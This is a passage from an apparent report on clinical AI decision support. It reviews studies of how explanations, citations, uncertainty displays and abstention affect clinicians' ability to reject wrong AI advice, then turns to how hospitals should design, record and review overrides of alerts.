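Every explanation made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the written explanation had the largest effect. The written explanation also produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the changes in the table stayed the same for models with different accuracy, the written explanation would beat the prediction alone for any model that was right more than about 58 percent of the time. Judged only by average accuracy,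 the written explanation would therefore look best, even though it made people worst at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

The researchers then gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT report on the published study, lead author Orson Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it.

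That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice but is no less accurate. Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right.

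The physicians gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from the written explanation (about 18), although this difference could be due to chance. But physicians who read the explanation could better judge when their own answers were likely to be right, even when the AI was wrong.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than a written argument, because the clinician can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied this in a 2026 preprint, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then read CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change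 their own answer.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But what they did with CORA's advice depended heavily on how they judged the citations:

| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
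| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The citations had some value as a check. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of CORA's answers, and the published percentages imply that 24 of those answers were wrong. A physician who rejected every answer for which most raters found no supporting source would have caught 13 of the errors, but would also have rejected 25 of the 168 correct answers. The other 11 errors came with a source that most raters thought supported the answer.

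The gap between 92 and 35 percent comes from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The study required everyone to rate the sources, but ordinary users may not open them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them.

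### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The most favourable recent result comes from a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

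In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain output. These figures do not support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. The reasoning format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right. That advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this left out the cases where the format could have mattered most. The reasoning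 probably helped some radiologists accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have doubted.

Explanations may work better when they consist of separate claims that a clinician can check by looking. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes such a system. Fourteen dermatologists marked recognised signs of melanoma in 3,611 images of skin lesions, and the researchers trained a neural network to find the same signs. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two of them, and it names each sign and outlines it on the image. The network still detects the signs, but anyone can follow the final step from signs to diagnosis.

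In a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9 percent accurate with plain AI predictions and 82.7 percent accurate with explanations (averaging their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions). With the explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The average gain seems real but small, and it does not show whether the dermatologists got better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

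Some direct evidence also suggests that an explanation can expose a mistake. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, members of the public interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, their judgements shifted towards the right answer after they saw the AI's explanation, apparently because its bad reasons made them reconsider. But these participants had no medical training and had started with a wrong answer, while the greater danger for clinicians is giving up a right one.

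### The dispute over whether clinicians need explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A clinician therefore cannot know whether the explanation for a particular patient is accurate. Rudin adds that interpretable models tend to perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as diagnoses and laboratory values.

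The pneumonia results support her on accuracy. Epic's second sepsis model is more complex and more accurate than its first, but Epic changed other things at the same time, so the improvement does not show that a readable model built the same way would have done worse. Her advice is harder to apply to a test such as ArteraAI's, whose input is an image with no ready-made list of meaningful features.

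The leukaemia example also shows that an explanation can describe the model accurately and still not be useful. Its Shapley values were exact, but a nurse could still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Even a fully readable model can be hard to use at the bedside if it has dozens of curves.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, thinks the demand for explanations is misplaced. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had evidence that it did. Medicine has also adopted many harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. In his view, hospitals should ask for careful proof that a tool is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and should not give up accuracy for a model that people can understand.

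The asthma case is the hardest test of this position. Reading a model and testing it catch different faults, and testing the pneumonia model on new patients from the same hospitals would have missed this one, because patients with asthma really did die less often there. The error would have appeared only once a hospital started sending them home. London can reply that predicting deaths under existing care and deciding whom to send home are separate uses, and that hospitals must test each. That is sound, but a trial of the second use would have put patients with asthma at risk to discover something that doctors could see in a list of rules.

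Ghassemi and colleagues agree with London that validation matters more than explanations of individual outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view for a different reason in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They argue that a post-hoc explanation gives users a false sense of understanding because it is a plausible story about an output that a different process produced. They want regulators to rely on evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials where needed, instead of requiring explanations. The biased X-ray models and the 30 percent figures from radiology both fit their warning.

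Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper that Ghassemi co-authored. They call for qualified experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, so that users can rely on its record without claiming to understand how it works. Such testing would help a hospital choose a tool, but it would help a clinician less with a single patient, because a good record does not show whether the system is wrong about her.

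Hildt argues that a clinician who receives an unexplained output can only decide whether to rely on it, without enough information to choose well. One of her examples is a trial in Copenhagen in which software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts identified no more of them than dispatchers who did not. Amann and colleagues, whom Hildt cites, suggest that an explanation would have made the dispatchers more willing to act on the alerts. Hildt also mentions the software's many false alarms as a possible cause, and no study has established which mattered.

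### Four purposes that need different information

People in this dispute often confuse four purposes of explanations: winning clinicians' trust, helping them detect errors, justifying decisions to patients, and auditing the model. An explanation that serves one purpose can fail at another.

Amann and colleagues' suggestion is mainly about trust, and explanations sometimes increase it, as the title of the 2023 melanoma study indicates. But more trust is good only if the tool is trustworthy. Lack and colleagues cite research in which apparent explanations increased trust even when their content was random. Clinicians' opinions of explanations are also a poor guide to how explanations affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on treating sepsis, how useful doctors said the explanations were did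 not correlate with how far they followed the AI.

A patient who asks why she should have chemotherapy usually wants to know how likely it is to help her and what harm it may do. She can learn this from a large trial, as with Oncotype DX, but not from a heatmap or a list of contributions. Lack and colleagues mention a stricter view, that a patient's consent is informed only if she knows the steps the system took to reach its output. Few patients could meet that standard for a laboratory test or a scanner, so it seems too demanding for software. But a patient has reason to ask whether the tool took her other illnesses into account.

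Post-hoc explanations seem most useful for audit. Colour over the bones in one X-ray could be a fluke, but an engineer who finds it in hundreds of them can suspect that the model has learned to recognise age, then check how well it performs on younger patients. She has time, many cases and a way to test her suspicion, which the participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study did not have. Ghassemi and colleagues accept the use of explanations for audit, and Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that explanation tools help with debugging. The discovery about asthma also came from an audit, carried out before the model reached patients.

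The evidence suggests that simpler information is better for detecting errors at the bedside. Melissa Beebe could argue against the BioButton because she knew what it measured, and she did not need to know how the software weighed its inputs. The participants who sent Daniel and Christine home might have gained more from one sentence saying that CORONET does not consider complications of chemotherapy than from a chart of everything it does consider. Wysocki and colleagues did not test such a sentence, but it would be very easy to add.

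## Which ways of presenting advice make it easier to disagree?

A hospital could add a sentence about what information a tool doesn't use, without changing the rest of the screen. Other designs change when the advice appears, how definite it looks, or whether it appears at all. Researchers have tested several of these designs, but often on members of the public, who may not respond to advice the way a nurse or an oncologist would.

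| Design | What changes | People in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The advice appears only after the user has answered | Lay people, veterinary radiologists |
| Showing uncertainty | The tool gives probabilities or several possible answers | Lay people, radiologists, veterinary radiologists |
| Abstention | The tool gives no answer in doubtful cases | Radiologists in breast screening |
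| Evidence for each option | The tool presents evidence instead of one answer | Lay people; intensive care clinicians saw a partial version |
| Splitting by data source | The tool gives a separate answer for each kind of data | Lay people only |

### Judging first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 American adults recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

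| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps undid nearly half of the damage from wrong suggestions, and the three versions worked about equally well. But overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants did worse when the AI was right. The figures suggest that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72 to about 67 percent. Participants also rated the system as more complex with a forcing step. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, people who enjoy mental effort clearly did better with a forcing step when the AI was wrong. For everyone else, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

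*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets forcing steps as changing how much effort people save by accepting advice. People accept advice unread partly to avoid the work of solving the problem, and someone who has already done that work saves much less.

In the closest test on clinicians, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them.

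Those who judged before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, reporting 65 percent of the findings it flagged, compared with 71 percent in the other group. For findings that experts seldom dispute, they were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96). This AI was right about 94 percent of all findings. At that rate, judging first would lose about 19 correct answers per 1,000 findings and gain two or three. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the differences are small and the groups were tiny, but it gets worse as the tool becomes more accurate.

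Judging first did not take longer; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But after seeing the AI's advice, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 findings, and they kept their own answer in about 95 percent of disagreements. A hospital that wants independent opinions might welcome this, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so they probably rejected a good deal of correct advice.

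Clinicians who judge a case before seeing advice do not always stick to their judgement. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment made their own estimates first, yet wrong advice still led them to abandon some correct ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

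Training clinicians to catch their own biases seems no more promising. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found that such training did not reduce medical students' errors. A 30-second wait on each alert would also take ten minutes from a nurse with 20 alerts in a shift, and she might spend that time on another patient instead of on the alert.

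### Showing uncertainty

A tool that gives a probability leaves more room for doubt than one that gives a verdict, but people who see both may respond mainly to the verdict. The veterinary radiologists saw the AI's confidence in every finding, with a red triangle if it reached 60 percent. Among those who saw the output at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20 percent when the confidence was 55 to 59 percent to 48 percent when it was 60 to 65, a bigger jump than a few points of confidence can justify. Among those who judged before seeing it, the share rose from 25 to 40 percent. The triangle, which appeared at a threshold the developers chose, therefore influenced the radiologists more than the number beside it.

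Removing the triangle might not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw plain probabilities and, on average, became no more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the value of probabilities depends on the task. Lay people worked on difficult problems with AI answers, 40 percent of which were wrong. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities for every option corrected 37.5 percent of the wrong answers, while those who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2 percent. On verbal logic problems, people who saw explanations corrected more (47.5 percent, against 35 percent with probabilities). Each group had only 20 people, and the difference on the puzzles could be due to chance.

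Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Suppose a model gives probabilities for four causes of breathlessness in patients with cancer. The hospital takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records the developers did not use for training. For each patient, it calculates an error score: 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.80, the score is 0.20.

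The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. For 90 percent coverage, the position of the cutoff is:

(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90

The cutoff is therefore the 90th score. A new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places among the old scores, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th score. If the cutoff is 0.75, the shortlist includes every diagnosis with an error score of 0.75 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

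A new patient, who is receiving immunotherapy for lung cancer, arrives short of breath:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Error score if true | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Pneumonitis (lung inflammation caused by the drug) | 0.33 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Cancer spreading through the lungs | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Heart failure | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |

The tool lists two remaining diagnoses, pneumonia and pneumonitis. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and pneumonitis with steroids, which can make an infection worse. A tool that displayed only "pneumonia" would have hidden that choice. Because this one shows both, an oncologist who suspects pneumonitis doesn't have to contradict the software.

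The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient, so this man does not necessarily have a 90 percent chance of having one of the two conditions (the model's own probabilities for them add up to 81 percent). Coverage can also differ greatly between groups. If the shortlist contains the right diagnosis for 95 percent of 900 common cases but only 45 percent of 100 unusual ones, it contains the right diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 patients and meets its 90 percent target. A hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for a group, such as patients with leukaemia, if it has enough past cases. The guarantee also fails if new patients differ systematically from the old ones, and no shortlist can contain a diagnosis that the model does not consider.

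Higher coverage makes the shortlist longer. For 99 percent coverage, the hospital would use the 99th score. If that score were 0.94, all four diagnoses would stay on the list and the doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) measured a similar trade-off in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Conformal prediction cut an AI system's errors in detecting cancer in 794 prostate biopsies from 14 to one, but the system marked 22 percent of its predictions as unreliable. On unusual types of tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system marked 80 percent of its predictions as unreliable. Someone would have had to examine those biopsies without the system's help, though they are the ones where a pathologist most needs to be careful.

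That study did not test how pathologists would respond to the marks. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with lay participants. Participants were more accurate with conformal shortlists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage, probably because they could infer from a short list that a case was easy. It is still unclear whether shortlists help doctors reject wrong advice.

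### Letting the tool decline to answer

A tool can withhold a doubtful answer and leave the case to a person, instead of giving the answer with a warning. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical example called CoDoC. CoDoC is a second program, developed at Google, that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's output or the clinicians' opinion. It never receives the scan, but learns from past patients how accurate the model and the clinicians each were at different levels of the model's score.

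An invented example with 1,000 past patients shows how this works:

| Model's score | Patients | Model right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 693 | 679 | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 200 | 130 | 170 | Clinicians |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 92 | 86 | Model |

The model alone gets 915 patients right and the clinicians alone get 935. Dividing the cases as in the last column gets 955 right, and the clinicians need to look at only 200.

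Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC would have cut false positives by 25 percent on past mammograms from the British screening programme, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66 percent. For tuberculosis, it helped with three of the five commercial models they tried. Both results were calculated from old records, in which clinicians had given their opinions before CoDoC existed, so the study could not show how they would behave if they received only the doubtful cases.

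The design leaves clinicians no opportunity to disagree with the model, because they receive only the cases it does not decide. If a woman had a very unusual tumour and a confidently low score, her case would not reach a clinician who could override the model.

Screening programmes have since used less drastic versions. In the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest AI scores. This reduced readings by 44 percent, and radiologists still saw every image. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed a German version in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software marked just over half of the mammograms as normal and left most of the rest unmarked. If a radiologist judged an image harmless but the software had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to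 look again.

Among about 260,000 women screened with the software, these late alerts appeared in 1.5 percent of examinations. Radiologists accepted roughly a quarter of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the software did not increase the rate at which women were called back for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

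The radiologists formed their own judgement before the alert appeared, and they rejected most of the alerts. Alerts were also rare enough for them to take each one seriously. This is the most encouraging evidence from practice for a design that lets clinicians disagree. The "normal" labels risk the opposite effect, because a radiologist who sees one may look less carefully.

Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule of this kind would have changed their lay participants' accuracy on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave it a much higher probability than the runner-up, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. All of the gain would have come from preventing people from rejecting the AI's right answers, since the share of its wrong answers that were corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 percent.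 Abstention can therefore improve decisions without making anyone better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

A tool that abstains from giving advice also has to show that it is doing so. During the first hour of a hospital stay, when Epic's sepsis scores may not yet be reliable, a screen that read "not yet assessed" would be safer than one that showed no alert.

### Evidence for each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation. Even if people have to think first, the software explains only the option it recommends and doesn't help them assess the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", which presents the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any.

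For the breathless patient, such a tool might list high fever as evidence for pneumonia and shadows in both lungs as evidence against it. For pneumonitis, it would list the recent immunotherapy and the shadows as evidence for and the fever as evidence against. The oncologist could add that the patient's grandson has had a chest infection all week, which is not in the record. She would be weighing evidence, as she does without software, and would have no override to justify because the tool would not make a recommendation.

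In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version of this approach and tested it on lay people, who judged house prices using evidence for and against each price range. The software measured each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the same quantity the nurse used to update the odds of sepsis. Participants were more accurate and relied on the software less than those who received a recommendation, but they also missed slightly more of its good advice.

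People seem to want to see the evidence behind a system's advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 online workers could open the documents behind an AI system's verdict. They overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source, whether or not the verdict was right. However, they used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation. If a hospital puts a fluent summary above the evidence, staff may read only the summary.

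Evaluative AI is likely to take more time on a ward, because a doctor can read one recommendation in seconds but needs much longer to read two columns of evidence for each of four diagnoses. It seems better suited to a tumour board than to a nurse responding to a sepsis alert. The software also still selects and weighs the evidence, so a fact it leaves out is as hard to notice as one missing from a list of feature contributions.

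### How intensive care clinicians negotiated

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) tested a partial version of this idea on 24 doctors and other clinicians who treat sepsis in intensive care. They used a copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known research program that nobody had tested on live patients. The program sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and laboratory results. For each group, it chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses by estimating which would have led to the best survival in past patients.

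Each clinician thought aloud while treating four patients from hospital records. The first patient came without advice, and the second came with a written recommendation. The third patient's recommendation included a chart of how much each feature contributed to it. The fourth patient's included a chart that ranked five treatments by the program's score and showed how often clinicians had chosen each one. The researchers picked moments when the program's advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

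The clinicians chose the recommended changes to both treatments in about 42 percent of cases, whichever display they saw. They had made the same choices in 33 percent of cases with no advice, so the program's influence looks small. But their comments revealed four ways of using it:

| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiated | 12 | Adopted some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others |
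| Considered | 3 | Took the whole recommendation when unsure and rejected it when sure |
| Trusted | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One negotiator did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to start with fluid and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another said he would use the program's figure for the amount of fluid once its general plan matched his own. Some of those who ignored the advice admitted that it still made them doubt themselves.

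Nobody knows whether negotiation helped, because these cases had no agreed right answer. The program had scored combinations of fluid and vasopressor, so a clinician who took the fluid but refused the vasopressor was following a plan that the program had scored differently, and perhaps badly.

Several clinicians liked comparing treatments on the ranked chart, and one called it the most convincing display. Others distrusted the figures showing what their colleagues had done, fearing that novices would copy common mistakes. On a seven-point scale, participants rated cases about one point harder with the ranked chart than without AI. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings.

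Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted more information from the bedside, which the program could not use. One said that if the AI's advice on fluid differed from his own view, "what I would do is walk into the room" and test how the patient's circulation responded to raised legs. None of the displays let clinicians answer that way. A "check first" option beside the recommended doses would suit these clinicians better than a choice between accepting and rejecting.

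### Splitting the advice by data source

Many newer tools, such as ArteraAI's prostate test, combine several kinds of data. A developer could show a separate risk estimate for each source, so that a urologist who distrusts the biopsy could see the risk based on the other data. Conflict between the estimates might also alert her that the combined one is unreliable.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* on 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience buying or assessing used cars. None were clinicians, and the researchers excluded professional car dealers. Each participant judged whether 16 cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right three-quarters of the time. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict, and half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications.

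The extra verdicts made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 74.7 percent of the right advice, up from 69.8 percent, but correctly overrode 35.8 percent of the wrong advice, down from 41.9 percent. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

When the photographs and specifications agreed, showing people this cut correct overrides from 37.5 to 25 percent. When they conflicted, correct overrides stayed at about 46 percent, so people made no use of the warning. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both situations, so agreement between the photographs and specifications was no reason to trust it.

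Agreement between two verdicts would sometimes be informative in a hospital, but less often than it appears. Both verdicts on each car came from the same language model, so they could share its mistakes. Similarly, a sepsis tool that scored laboratory orders and doctors' notes separately might show the two in agreement when both reflected one doctor's suspicion.

If clinicians responded as the car buyers did, splitting the advice would improve overall accuracy only if the tool was right more than about 55 percent of the time. Roughly one in seven sepsis alerts is right, which is far below that threshold. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict implies about the tool's reliability. They have not tested either change, and a hospital would first have to check whether conflicts predict errors among its own patients.

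## How should an override be built, recorded and reviewed?

A clinician who disagrees with a tool's advice needs a way to act on that disagreement. The hospital has usually decided most of the rules before she meets the patient: whether the software blocks her, who may overrule it, whether she must give a reason, what happens to the order in the meantime, who is notified and who reads the record later. Hospitals also need to make these rules clear to staff. Melissa Beebe and UC Davis, for example, disagreed about whether she could skip a blood draw without a doctor's approval.

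### Hard stops and soft stops

A soft stop lets the clinician continue after acknowledging a warning or giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks the action until someone else approves it. Researchers use the terms loosely. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves "hard stop" for alerts that require a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. Two studies of hard stops may therefore have tested alerts that were not equally hard to get past, and the difference could be large.

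In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the best-known trial, which tested what its researchers called a nearly hard stop. The stop applied to orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. If clinicians in the control group ordered both drugs, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, as was already the practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

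Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 hard stops (57 percent) and in 20 of 148 comparable cases in the control group (13.5 percent). The university's ethics board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the control group should go without it. About six months into the trial, the board ended it early because of four delays in treatment. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient went without a preventive course. Another patient received warfarin one day late, and a fourth received it three days late. In the four patients' records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

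Of the 52 patients in that group whose care involved an alert, four had necessary treatment delayed, or about one in 13. Nobody knows whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to justify these delays, because the trial measured orders and not bleeds. The effect on prescribing also weakened after the first three months.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. It described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor ordering warfarin read that she should stop the antibiotic first, with no mention of patients who urgently needed both.

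Milder friction sometimes has no effect. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested warnings about taking warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. An alert that clinicians had to answer did no better than a standard one they could ignore.

A systematic review of hard stops found that they worked better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. Eleven studies in the review reported unintended consequences, including delayed care, more frequent alerts and clinicians avoiding the blocked step. According to TechTarget, one of the studies suggested that staff accepted the hard stops because they were rare.

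A hard stop is easiest to defend when the blocked action is nearly always wrong, a delay does little harm, and someone with the authority to lift the block can respond immediately. A rule that stops a nurse from declining a sepsis alert does not meet the first condition, because roughly six in seven alerts were false in the hospital data described earlier.

### Who may decline, and what happens meanwhile

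A soft stop is little use to a nurse if only a doctor's login can clear it. Even a nurse who can cancel an order may be unable to replace it, as Adam Hart found with his dialysis patient. One workable rule would let any nurse caring for the patient pause an order, and a prescriber would then have to cancel, change or confirm it within a set time.

Whether an order goes ahead during the pause should depend on what the order is for. For the leukaemia patient in the earlier example, the blood test could go ahead while the large volume of fluid waited. In the Philadelphia trial, a blocked drug stayed blocked until someone acted, which is dangerous if everyone assumes that someone else has already acted.

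The hospital also has to decide whom the software notifies and what happens if that person does not reply. Nurses at Duke University Hospital said they could wait an hour or two for an emergency doctor who was busy with a resuscitation (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*). If a nurse pauses fluids at 2:00 and the doctor has not answered by 2:15, the software should page a second doctor.

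An override should also expire, because the patient may get worse. The first version of Duke's sepsis software had a "snooze" that hid a patient from the nurses' screen for 12 hours. The second version removed the snooze so every patient stayed visible.

### What a reason can record

Stock reasons such as "will monitor" give little information, so researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate by checking it against the patient's chart and published guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent overall, and from 0 to 95 percent for drug interactions alone. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so the range is probably due more to differences in the alerts and criteria than to careless reviewing. All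 five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

Allergy overrides were mostly appropriate in this review, but in the two Saudi hospitals described earlier they were inappropriate more often than any other kind. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's figures to decide which alerts to switch off.

A better list of reasons would identify what the clinician is objecting to, so that the record reaches someone who can fix it. For a sepsis alert, it might look like this:

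| Reason | Example | Who should act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | A heart rate charted for another patient | Staff who maintain the record |
| A fact is missing from the record | An uncharted catheter | The patient's own team |
| The prediction seems wrong | Fever that began with a transfusion | The group that monitors the model |
| The treatment is unsuitable | Fluid for a patient whose kidneys have failed | The committee that writes the protocol |
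| The team is already treating | Antibiotics given an hour ago | Whoever sets the alert rules |
| The patient refuses | A patient who wants comfort care only | The patient's doctor |

Choosing a reason from a short list takes a few seconds, and people do not necessarily overuse an easy override. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians could get past the block by entering a single reason, without calling anyone, and they did so for only seven alerts.

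The software can record the rest automatically. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, describe a test program for mental health software that logs the model's original output, the clinician's action, the final assessment and the time. It has separate categories for raising the model's estimate, lowering it and putting off the decision, which a hospital might otherwise group together as "override". Their finding that a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23 percent is not evidence about real psychologists, because the psychologists were simulated and their programming turned some overrides into acceptances. A hospital should also store the version of the model and what was on the screen, since a later update could make the decision impossible to reconstruct.

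### Three systems in practice

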